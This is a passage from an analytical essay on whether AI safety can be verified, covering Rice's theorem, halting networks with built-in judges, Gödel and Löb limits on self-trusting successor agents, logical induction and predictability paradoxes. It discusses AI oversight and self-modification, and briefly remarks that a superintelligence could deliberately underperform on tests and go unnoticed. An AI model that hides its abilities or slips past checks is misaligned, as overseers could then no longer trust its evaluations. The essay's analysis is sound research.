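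This method makes the problem decidable but still intractable. If the agent's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible requests of 100 tokens. A computer that had tested a trillion requests a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10^29 of them.

Any real deployment is finite in this sense, because a computer that runs for a year takes finitely many steps and receives a finite amount of data. The obstacles to checking it are the amount of computation required and the lack of D, the state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues give their checker D as an input, but people checking a real AI don't know what it will read or who will talk to it.

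### Building from proven parts

A more practical response is to design systems that are easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues take this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025; preprint 2024, titled *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*). They agree with the impossibility result and emphasise the word "arbitrary" in it.

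Melo and colleagues assume that someone has written a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They call an AI aligned if the judge would approve its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every possible AI. But engineers could start with a few parts that they have proved are aligned, and combine them only in ways that they have proved preserve alignment. Everything they build would then be aligned, so they wouldn't need to check it afterwards. Similarly, anyone who starts with the number 2 and only adds numbers they already have can produce endlessly many numbers, all of them even.

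Melo and colleagues apply the idea to halting. Each layer of a standard neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. If its input is L bits long, someone could run it on all 2^L possible inputs and have the judge check each output, though they grant that this would be intractable. Putting the judge inside the system takes far less computation. The judge examines each output the network produces, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default instead. As long as the network and the judge always finish, the system never releases an output the judge rejects, and no one has to predict what the network will produce.

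The check then depends entirely on the judge. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main difficulty, and their worked example only checks that a cat detector's confidence score stays between 0 and 1. To recognise harm to people, a judge would have to work out what an output will cause in the world, which is much of what Harm was supposed to compute.

A language model normally stops when it produces an end marker, but nothing guarantees that it will, so developers cap the number of tokens. An agent runs the model repeatedly, and the sequence of outputs can be harmful even if the judge approves each one. For example, a judge might accept any transfer under £1,000, and an agent could then empty an account in twenty steps. Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole agent to reach a final state, one that it can never leave, within a set number of steps. They suggest limiting the agent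 to something like 2^80 possible states, with about 32 final states so that specialists could study each of those. Checking all 2^80 states would still take about 38 million years for a machine that checked a billion a second, or about 38 years for a million such machines.

A step counter outside the agent would enforce the limit. Melo and colleagues also propose a mathematical incentive, U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds every possible reward. They describe this as a guarantee of halting, but it works only if the agent pursues U. The counter is safer because it doesn't assume that an AI pursues the objective its designers gave it, which is the question Melo and colleagues set out to answer.

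Melo and colleagues also state that once halting is decidable, other properties become decidable too. This is true for their networks, whose inputs have a fixed size, but not for systems that accept inputs of any length. Englert's railway switch always finishes promptly, yet no algorithm can tell in every case whether some sequence of signals would make it dangerous. Guaranteed halting therefore makes alignment possible to check only when inputs are also limited, and, as Melo and colleagues write, it does not make any system aligned.

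### All finite machines at once

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that using only finite machines that always halt does not solve the problem. (AGI is a common name for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Exhaustive search can settle whether a single finite machine is safe, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AGI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn itself into. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

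In logic, a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations among them, such as five computers and a list of which can send messages to which. A first-order sentence makes a claim about the objects using words like "every", "some", "and" and "not". An example is "every computer can send a message to some other computer". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order sentence is true in all finite structures, or even list all the sentences that are true in all of them.

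The proof turns the run of a Turing machine into a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. For any machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a table in which the first row matches M's starting tape, each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and some row contains the halting state. A finite table can fit this description only if M halts, and if M does halt, the table of its run fits. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that could recognise such truths would solve the halting problem.

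An engineer doesn't need a guarantee over this whole class to check one data centre, because it is a single structure. Nor does she need one to cover all networks of up to 1,000 computers, each with a fixed amount of storage, because they make up a finite list. But she sometimes has good reason to ask for more, because a network may grow without any planned limit, and an AI that can buy computers or rewrite its software won't keep the configuration that its engineers tested.

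But even then she only needs to prove that one sentence is true in all finite structures, and people routinely prove such sentences. Suppose the computers in a network all have different serial numbers, and the one with the lowest number is in charge. Every finite set of different numbers has exactly one lowest member, so exactly one computer is in charge, however large the network is. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can settle every claim about all finite structures. That is no reason to think her claim is one of the hard ones, but it does mean that if she fails to find a proof, she has no general method to use instead.

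Gumbau Mezquita sums up the finite case as a trilemma, in which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every system and specification. This is right, and engineers already work within this limit, usually by giving up completeness and redesigning whatever the verifier fails to approve.

### Safety after self-modification

Certifying that a system is safe today may not help much if the system can rewrite itself tomorrow. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that takes any program and returns its successor, and assumes that what the successor computes depends only on what the original computes. Two further assumptions are that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never returns anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its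 status as safe or unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because whether a program keeps its status also depends only on what the program computes.

The preprint then makes a stronger claim, that no algorithm can take a program we know to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. This does not follow, and an example in the preprint contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the rule produces successors that can answer only when the input is 0, so no successor is safe. If we know a program is safe, we can correctly predict without any computation that its successor won't be. The theorem still holds in this example, but only because no algorithm can tell in every case whether the original program was safe.

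A weaker claim is true, that no algorithm can decide for every safe program whether its successor will also be safe. For example, each program in a family might only answer arithmetic questions and store some other program T that it never runs. Its successor will run T and do harm if T stops. All the original programs are safe, but deciding which successors are safe would solve the halting problem. The example works because the rule for making successors has them run unexamined code, and engineers could choose a different rule. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if a system may make only changes from a small, fixed set, though the system would lose some of its ability to improve itself.

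This concession undermines the preprint's main conclusion, that only a system which has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. Suppose a translation program learns new words every day and passes each output through a fixed filter that it cannot alter. Even if the program never stops changing, it will not print a word that the filter removes. How much a superintelligence could improve under restrictions like this is an open question that computability theory does not answer.

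Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding AI supervisors only moves the problem. A supervisor weaker than the AI can examine only a finite part of its behaviour, and for any finite set of tests there is a system that passes them all and fails on some other input. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this limit would be just as hard to certify as the AI, and so would that supervisor's supervisor. The point about tests is correct, but a checker that reads code and proofs is not limited to tests. Coq, which checked the busy beaver proof, is simple compared with many of the things people prove with it.

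### Several AIs with different goals

In a preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue that any AGI must be computationally universal, so its behaviour cannot be fully predicted or controlled from outside. They accept that perfect alignment is impossible and propose an ecosystem of AIs with different goals that hold one another in check. A peer-reviewed version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026.

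The premise has the same gap as Assumption 2, because the ability to run any program does not make everything a system does unpredictable. But the proposal does not depend on the premise, and could be sensible even if alignment were merely difficult. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues support it by calculating that the chance of independent agents all becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five agents has a 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent and rises with every agent added, so more agents make people safer only if the harmless ones can restrain the harmful ones.

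The calculation also requires independence, and the experiments give some reason to doubt it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues staged ten ethical debates among language models, with 1,029 comments in all. In some, a human provocateur challenged commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude. In the rest, two openly available models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, argued for extreme positions against other open models. The commercial models rarely shifted their opinions, while the open models shifted often and expressed a wider range of views. The researchers interpret this variety as resilience. Yet Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama influenced most of the other open models, so these agents were far from independent. The debates measured changes of opinion, not whether one AI could stop another from doing harm, which remains untested.

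### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived, because whether a program "displays superintelligence" is undecidable. But Rice's theorem does not quite cover this property, because it does not apply to running time, and intelligence depends partly on speed. For example, a program that took a trillion years to choose each chess move would not outperform anyone, even if every move were perfect.

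*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a January preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives a more careful version. It defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and limits on time, memory and other resources, so a system could count as an AGI for one mix of tasks but not for another. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can correctly certify, for every agent, whether it is an AGI, and infers that an AI cannot base its self-improvement on certifying its own generality.

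The budget causes a problem for this proof because Rice's theorem applies to the class of all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar considers only agents that stay within the budget. The wrapper in the proof of Rice's theorem may have to run another program for any length of time, so it may exceed the budget. If the list of tasks is finite and the budget is a fixed number of steps, a checker can run each agent on every task. Certification may still be undecidable when there are infinitely many tasks, but that would need a separate proof, like the one for the railway switch.

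People usually recognise intelligence without a formal guarantee. Spectators recognised Deep Blue's strength in 1997 by watching it beat Kasparov, without a method for grading every possible chess program from its code. A superintelligence that tried to do well on tests would give similar evidence. One that deliberately did badly might go unnoticed, but people can hide their abilities too, and we can explain why that works without the halting problem.

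## What do Gödel's theorems prevent anyone from proving about an AI?

Turing's and Rice's theorems don't settle whether anyone could prove that a particular AI is safe. Any such proof has to start from axioms, and in 1931 Gödel showed that no usable set of axioms is enough to answer even every question about whole numbers.

### The two incompleteness theorems

Gödel's theorems apply to any formal system F that meets three conditions. F must be consistent, which means that it cannot prove both a statement and its negation. A program must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom of F. F must also contain enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, which is also enough to describe the steps of a computation. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, contains more than enough arithmetic.

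According to the first incompleteness theorem, every such system F has a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel's proof assumed a condition slightly stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.) According to the second, F cannot prove its own consistency.

These theorems don't apply to some useful systems because those systems contain too little arithmetic. Alfred Tarski showed that the usual axioms for adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers are enough to prove or disprove every statement in those terms. Gumbau Mezquita notes that this is possible because the axioms are too weak to single out the whole numbers.

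The first theorem follows from the halting problem if we also assume that F proves only true statements about which programs stop. Suppose F could prove or disprove every statement of the form "program p stops on input x". We could then write a program that checks all possible proofs in order of length until it finds one showing that p stops on x or one showing that it never does. This program would always end with the right answer, so it would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible. There must therefore be at least one such statement that F can neither prove nor disprove.

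In every unsettled case, p runs forever on x, but F contains no proof that it does. If p stopped, a list of every step of the run would be a proof that it stops, and F has enough arithmetic to express that proof. The survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a machine that lists the theorems of a system and stops if it finds one stating that this same machine never stops. If it found that theorem, it would stop, and the system would contain proofs both that it stops and that it doesn't. So if the system is consistent, the machine runs forever and the system cannot prove that it does.

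### A program that searches for a contradiction

We can use the second theorem to construct a program that looks more like a safety problem. Let `act()` be a function that does something people never want to happen, such as opening the floodgates of a dam.

```
search():
    for each possible proof in F, shortest first:
        if it is a valid proof that 0 = 1:
            act()
            stop
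```

If F is consistent, it has no proof that 0 = 1, so the program never opens the floodgates. If F is inconsistent, it proves every statement, and the program will eventually find a proof that 0 = 1. So `search` never acts exactly when F is consistent, and F can prove this equivalence because we can carry out the reasoning within F. If F also proved that `search` never acts, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) derives the same equivalence for a machine that lists a system's consequences and halts at the first contradiction.

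A consistent system can even prove, wrongly, that `search` will act. Suppose we add the axiom "F is inconsistent" to F. If F is consistent, the enlarged system is consistent too, because F cannot refute the new axiom. Yet the enlarged system easily proves that the floodgates will open. Proofs that something never happens are more reliable. If a consistent system proves that a program never acts, then it never does, because if it did, the system could also prove that it acts by tracing the run, and would contradict itself. Many safety claims have this form. An engineer who relies on a proof of one needs her axioms to be consistent, even if some of what they imply is false.

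Programmers have built versions of `search` as Turing machines for ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, which are enough to derive almost all ordinary mathematics. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (2016), Aaronson announced the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. His student Adam Yedidia had built it with about 7,900 states. The 748-state machine followed later that year, and smaller ones have been built since.

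BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page maintained by busy beaver enthusiasts, lists a 432-state machine from August 2025, followed by four smaller record-setters between 11 and 21 October 2026, with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. Some of the discoverers used ChatGPT to find their machines, and several used Claude to write computer-checkable proofs. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the 230-state machine works with a surprisingly small theory that is consistent exactly when standard set theory is. The program is shorter because the theory has fewer axioms. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine held the record in early November 2026, and its table of rules would fit in about 525 bytes.

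Nobody knows exactly how small such a machine can be, but the smallest has been proved to have between 6 and 215 states. ZF determines the fifth busy beaver value, because the proof completed in 2024 uses no methods beyond ZF. After researchers discovered how large the sixth value is, Aaronson (2025), in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, wondered whether ZF might already fail to determine the value for seven, eight or nine states, but this is a guess.

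### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin found another large family of true statements that no fixed system can prove. For every F that meets Gödel's conditions, there is a number L such that F cannot prove of any particular string that its Kolmogorov complexity is greater than L. Yet all but finitely many strings have complexity greater than L, because only finitely many programs have length L or less.

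To see why, consider a program that searches the proofs in F until it finds one that some string s has complexity greater than L, and then prints s. The program has to contain the rules for checking proofs in F and the number L. Suppose the rules and the search take 10,000 bits, and L is one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. If this 10,020-bit program found such a proof, it would print a string that supposedly requires more than a million bits. The program's run would itself be a proof that s has complexity of at most 10,020 bits, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore contains no such proof.

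You can still be almost certain that a string is complex. If you toss a fair coin two million times, the chance that the resulting string has a complexity of one million bits or less is below 1 in 2^999,999. But F cannot prove that the string you got has a complexity above one million bits.

It may be tempting to conclude that nobody can prove anything about a system more complex than their axioms. The axioms of ZF fit on a page, and an AI with a trillion weights is far more complex. But Chaitin's theorem only limits proofs that a string's complexity is high. If a network's last step squeezes every result into the range from 0 to 1, a short proof shows that its output always lies in that range, whatever the trillion weights are. (Incompleteness also limits what anyone can prove about how good a predictor is, as Shane Legg showed in 2006.)

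### Do the unprovable statements matter?

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from Gödel's theorems that an AGI could be safe even though its safety can't be proved in F. A verifier that relied on F would therefore either refuse to certify some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. Some possible systems are safe without a proof in F, including `search` if F is consistent. But this gives no reason to think that an AI somebody wants to build is one of them. Even if it were, a safety claim that can't be proved in F may be provable from other axioms.

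For example, in November 2026 another post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. ZF, which is stronger, can prove that New Foundations is consistent and therefore that the machine never halts.

We can strengthen F in a similar way. Anyone who believes that F is consistent can add its consistency as a new axiom, and then easily prove that `search` never acts. The stronger system cannot prove its own consistency either, but we can add that too, and so on. Turing studied such sequences in the 1930s. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if we choose each stage well, every true statement that a checkable property holds for all whole numbers becomes provable at some stage. "This program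 does no harm at step n, for every n" is such a statement if a program can check each step for harm. Solomon Feferman later extended the result to every true statement of arithmetic by adding a stronger principle than consistency at each stage.

The steps are hard to choose. The sequence has to continue beyond all the finite stages, which requires someone to choose a notation, in effect a program that generates the earlier stages. No mechanical test can always tell a valid notation from an invalid one. In Turing's proof, recognising that the right notation is valid is as hard as recognising that the original statement is true, so his method is not a practical way to discover new truths. Li and colleagues infer that whatever a rule-following system lacks has to come from outside it. This is true of F, but the outside source could be another program with stronger axioms, and a person who adds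 an axiom has no guarantee of choosing well.

Gödel's theorems also don't prevent us from proving facts about a program's first N steps on a given input. Any true statement about those steps has a proof in F, because a list of the steps is enough to prove it. If the list is too long for anyone to write down, the obstacle is intractability.

An engineer may never need to prove one of the unprovable statements. Programmers deliberately designed the machines on the wiki's list to lead to unprovable questions, usually by building in a search for a contradiction. An engineer who found such a search in front of the floodgate controls could delete it. It would be more worrying if ordinary code often led to unprovable questions. If Aaronson's guess is right, some tiny machines that nobody designed for the purpose do lead to them, and Antihydra might be an example.

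However, a long failure to find a proof is weak evidence that there isn't one. In 2016 Yedidia also built a machine with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several checkers on its 17 million lines and found every step valid. Further checks of a 76,000-line version also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), though formal recognition will take longer. If the proof stands, Yedidia's machine never halts, and this was provable even though mathematicians failed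 to find a proof for 167 years.

When engineers have no proof that an AI is safe, the reason is usually more ordinary than Gödel's theorems. Perhaps nobody has written down precisely what "safe" means, or the proof is too difficult, or the AI isn't safe.

A forecaster can assign a very high probability to the floodgates staying shut without a proof, because mathematicians have used ZF's axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. This evidence isn't conclusive, but it is stronger than the evidence for most things people rely on.

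### An accurate system that people trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply Gödel's reasoning to the AI itself. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The result depends on how they define these terms. Their system may answer a question or abstain by returning "don't know". It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It is trusted if a group of people assume, for theoretical or practical reasons, that it is accurate. It is capable of human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

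One of the problems they consider is whether a given program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. Let A be the AI system, and suppose for simplicity that it uses no randomness and always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program much like `opposite`:

```
godel_program():
    if A(godel_program) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A returned "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and A would be wrong. So an accurate A never returns "well-behaved" for this program, and the program therefore reaches its last line and stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and prove that the program is well-behaved, so people can solve a problem that A can't. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish.

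Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, as long as A always finishes and doesn't enter such a state itself while checking. For any time limit of T steps, they also describe a program with a short proof that it doesn't stop within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" about it unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. Finally, they replace accuracy with a weaker requirement, calibration, which here means that any probability A gives must be within 0.25 of the true one. If A is calibrated and always finishes, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but A abstains on it every time.

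These results are correct, but the definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that people don't meet it either. Suppose Alice is never wrong, and Bob trusts her. A program phones Alice to ask whether it will stop. If she answers "yes", it loops forever, and if she gives any other answer, it stops. Bob can prove that the program will stop, but Alice can't tell the program so without being wrong. By the definition, Alice isn't capable of human-level reasoning, because Bob has solved a problem that she can't. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they accept that A could solve a vast number of interesting problems. Its developers could train a new version to solve `godel_program`, but there would then be another program that the new version couldn't solve.

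Bob also has no insight that Alice lacks. She could make the same argument in her diary by writing, "If I am never wrong, this program will stop." She just can't give the answer to a program that will do the opposite of what she says. An AI system could print a similar conditional statement.

The theorem is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to predict an AI. If people know that A is accurate and always finishes, they can work out exactly what it will return for `godel_program`. Both "well-behaved" and "not well-behaved" would be wrong, so A must return "don't know". People need only those two facts to make this prediction, even though A may be far more capable than they are. It is much harder to establish that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that trust can rest on incomplete evidence or mistaken assumptions, and if A is not accurate, the prediction may be wrong.

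The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989) argued from Gödel's theorems that the human mind cannot be a machine. For any machine that reasons within a formal system, they said, a human mathematician can see the truth of a statement that the machine can't prove. The standard rebuttal is that she can see only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, she would need to know that the system is consistent. If the system captured all of her own mathematical reasoning, she could not be sure of that, because people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Turing had already answered a similar argument in his 1950 reply that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free from such limitations.

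### Can an AI trust its successor?

Gödel's second theorem causes a problem for an AI that requires proof before it builds another AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes an agent that acts only if it can prove in F that the action meets some standard, such as being safe. The action might be building a successor. If the successor is more intelligent, then by Vinge's principle the agent can't know exactly what it will do, so the agent has to approve the successor's design instead.

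Suppose the successor will follow the same rule and use the same axioms. The argument for approving it seems easy. The successor will act only when it has a proof in F that the action is safe, and anything provable in F is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent cannot prove the middle step. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof in F", and F ⊢ P for the claim that F proves P. Then, for any statement P:

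If F ⊢ (□P → P), then F ⊢ P.

F can prove "if P has a proof in F, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F proves □P → P, and let F* be F with the added axiom "not P". F* proves that P has no proof in F, because if it had one, P would be true. But if P has no proof in F, then adding "not P" to F cannot lead to a contradiction. So F* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so F* is inconsistent. Therefore "not P" leads to a contradiction in F, and F proves P.

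The agent can therefore rely on the successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent could have proved the action safe itself. That defeats much of the purpose of building a more intelligent successor. If we tried to fix this by adding to F the principle that everything F proves is true, F would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The agent can still approve a successor whose outputs all pass through a fixed filter, if it can prove that the filter works. But the successor can then do only what the filter classifies as safe.

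A successor with weaker axioms also avoids the problem. Let F consist of a weaker system, G, and the axiom that whatever G proves is true. An agent that uses F can then approve a successor that uses G. But that successor can't approve another agent that uses G, so the axioms have to become weaker with every generation. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms, each stating that whatever the next weaker system proves is true, can have at most a hundred generations of descendants. The last generation could prove the least, though people would presumably want it to be the most capable.

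Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that more elaborate systems allow an endless line of agents, each approving the next. One of these systems uses an unspecified number as a kind of countdown, so the axioms can stay the same from one generation to the next. They considered such methods only a partial solution and had no satisfactory way to extend them to agents that reason with probabilities.

An agent that trusts its future versions too easily can also fail. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe an agent that has to press a button at some point but doesn't mind when. It reasons that it can leave the button alone today, because tomorrow's version will only do things that ensure the button gets pressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

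Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle only for an agent that insists on certainty. Current language models don't act only on proofs, and their developers choose new versions largely by testing them. A test can give an agent good reason to trust its successor without proving anything about all of the successor's future actions.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

An agent that accepts a high probability instead of a proof needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Standard probability theory doesn't help much, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof. For example, it requires you to be certain of the trillionth digit of π before you calculate it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that gives statements sensible probabilities before anyone has proved or refuted them.

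The idea comes from betting markets. Every day, the algorithm sets prices for a finite list of statements, while a theorem prover works through the consequences of F. If a share in a statement pays a dollar when the statement is true, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 per cent. The traders are programs that use the prices so far to decide quickly what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its potential winnings grow without limit while its potential losses stay below some fixed amount. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

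Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the traders' combined bets make almost no profit.

This requirement has strong consequences. Suppose a fast program generates an endless list of provable statements, but each proof takes much longer to find than the last. If the prices of these statements stayed low, a trader could make unlimited money by buying every one. The prices must therefore approach one dollar, even though the theorem prover falls further behind. If no fast trader can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

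A logical inductor also gives reasonable probabilities for `search`. If F is consistent, the inductor's probability that `search` acts within the current day's time limit approaches zero, whatever computable rule sets the time limits. The rule could allow 2^n steps on day n, or a number that grows far faster. However, the inductor's probability that `search` ever acts approaches a number strictly between zero and one, because a logical inductor never completely rules out a statement that F cannot refute. So even in the limit, the inductor does not assign probability one to the floodgates staying shut.

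Self-reference is less of a problem for a logical inductor than for Panigrahy and Sharan's systems. Consider a statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders would buy it if its price were clearly below 50 cents, because it would then be true, and sell it if its price were clearly above. The prices of such statements therefore approach 50 cents as the days pass. A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future prices. Roughly, its price for a statement today, conditional on that statement's price being above 90 cents next year, is about 90 cents or more. Löb's theorem denies this kind of trust to an agent that needs proof. But the inductor's trust is only approximate, and it doesn't automatically extend to a successor with a different design.

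These guarantees are all about what happens in the limit, and none gives a date by which the prices will be good. A trader can win a finite amount, so the prices can be badly wrong for a long time. Someone could replace the first billion days of prices with random numbers, and the algorithm would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is also far too slow for practical use. An engineer who wants to know whether an AI will open the floodgates next month can't rely on today's price just because the prices will eventually be right. She would have to check how the algorithm had done on similar questions, as she would with any other forecaster.

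## Can an agent always do the opposite of what is predicted?

Even a good forecaster can fail if the system she is forecasting reads her forecasts. Suppose she announces that an AI will keep the floodgates shut, and the AI opens them because she said it wouldn't. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that such defiance makes some behaviour unpredictable in principle, even if everything people do follows from the laws of physics.

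### Scriven's defiant agent

Scriven imagined an agent whose strongest motive is to prove predictions about her wrong. If a predictor announces what she will do, she does something else. Keeping the prediction secret may not help, because an agent with the same information and enough computing power can work it out. Reversing the prediction to allow for her contrariness doesn't help either, since she defies whatever prediction he settles on.

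In their reply, Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that the predictor's failure is significant only if he had enough computing power to do the job. But how much he needs depends on how much calculation the agent does, and how much she needs depends on him. Suppose he must go through her whole calculation and then take 1,000 more steps, while she must go through his and then take 1,000 more. If P and A are the numbers of steps available to the predictor and the agent, they can both finish only if

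P ≥ A + 1,000 and A ≥ P + 1,000.

The predictor and the agent cannot both have enough steps to finish. If the predictor has enough, the agent runs out before she learns his prediction, and he is right. If the agent has enough, the predictor never reaches a prediction and can only guess. Scriven tacitly assumed that both could finish, but Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept this.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an agent who defies him. Scriven made the much stronger claim that a single agent could defy every predictor. Turing's theorem also supports only the weaker kind of claim, since every checker fails on some program but no single program defeats every checker. Lewis and Richardson also consider an agent with no limit on her calculations, who waits as long as necessary to find out the prediction. If she could exist, so could an equally unlimited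 predictor, and the two would calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

Computing speed decides whether an agent can do the opposite of a prediction when she has to work it out herself, but not when she is told it. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box that flashes red when fed the prediction "green" and green when fed "red". Such a box is easy to build, and a faster predictor would do no better against it, because the box doesn't have to calculate the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, object to Lewis and Richardson on these grounds. They require the predictor to write down a prediction at a fixed time, which leaves the agent time to read it and react.

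### Why the prediction fails

Let the prediction P and the action A each be 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A. An agent who reads the prediction and defies it makes A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

Yet the agent's behaviour may be easy to foresee. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. The agent will then choose 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can know this in advance. But the predictor can't write 1 on the slip of paper the agent will read, because she would then choose 0.

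Rummens and Cuypers explain this by distinguishing external predictors, which are outside the universe, from embedded predictors, which are part of it. An external predictor's prediction has no effect on anything in the universe, and the predictor can correctly calculate from the laws and starting conditions both what an embedded predictor will write and what the agent will do. An embedded predictor's prediction is a physical event with effects of its own. The laws and starting conditions determine both that prediction and the agent's action, but nothing guarantees that the two will match, so an embedded predictor can't always predict the action correctly, even in a deterministic universe.

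Predictors embedded in the system they predict often succeed because their effects on it are too small to matter. An astronomer predicting Jupiter's orbit can ignore her computer's gravitational pull on the planet. An engineer who predicts an AI's next action and tells nobody is in a similar position, unless the AI can learn of the prediction some other way.

Ismael gives two reasons why no part of a deterministic universe could predict everything in it. First, it could never know the universe's total state. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event tomorrow can depend on influences that nobody here could have detected today. Second, when a predictor has to reveal its prediction to the box, any calculation of what the box will do depends on the prediction itself. The predictor would first have to predict its own prediction, then revise it in light of that, and so on.

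As Ismael recognises, the box is easy to predict when somebody else supplies the prediction it reads. An onlooker who sees a friend type "green" knows that the red light will flash, and she doesn't need to know the state of the universe. Her prediction fails only when it is the box's input, so ignorance of distant events doesn't explain the failure.

*The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* disputes the philosopher Victor Gijsbers's claim that every case of the paradox stems from undecidability and Turing's theorem. The box supports this objection, because it has only two possible inputs and anyone can list what it does with each. Ismael likewise holds that a predictor who could solve the halting problem would be no better off. The box does resemble the program `opposite`, which runs a checker to predict whether it will stop and then does the reverse. Turing's proof and the box share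 a diagonal argument, but the box needs only one flash of a light, whereas Turing's conclusion concerns infinitely many programs.

According to *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024), the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. That is reasonable if the predictor can keep the prediction secret, but it is less helpful to a predictor who has to publish it.

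### Questions that no device can answer about itself

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit, which doesn't require a defiant agent. He starts with the set of all possible histories of a universe. An inference device is anything in that universe with a setup and a conclusion. The setup is everything that goes into preparing the device, including the question, and the conclusion is "yes" or "no". The device could be a computer, a telescope with an astronomer, or a person trying to remember something.

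Write X(u) for the device's setup in history u, Y(u) for its conclusion, and Γ(u) for the fact that somebody wants to know, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

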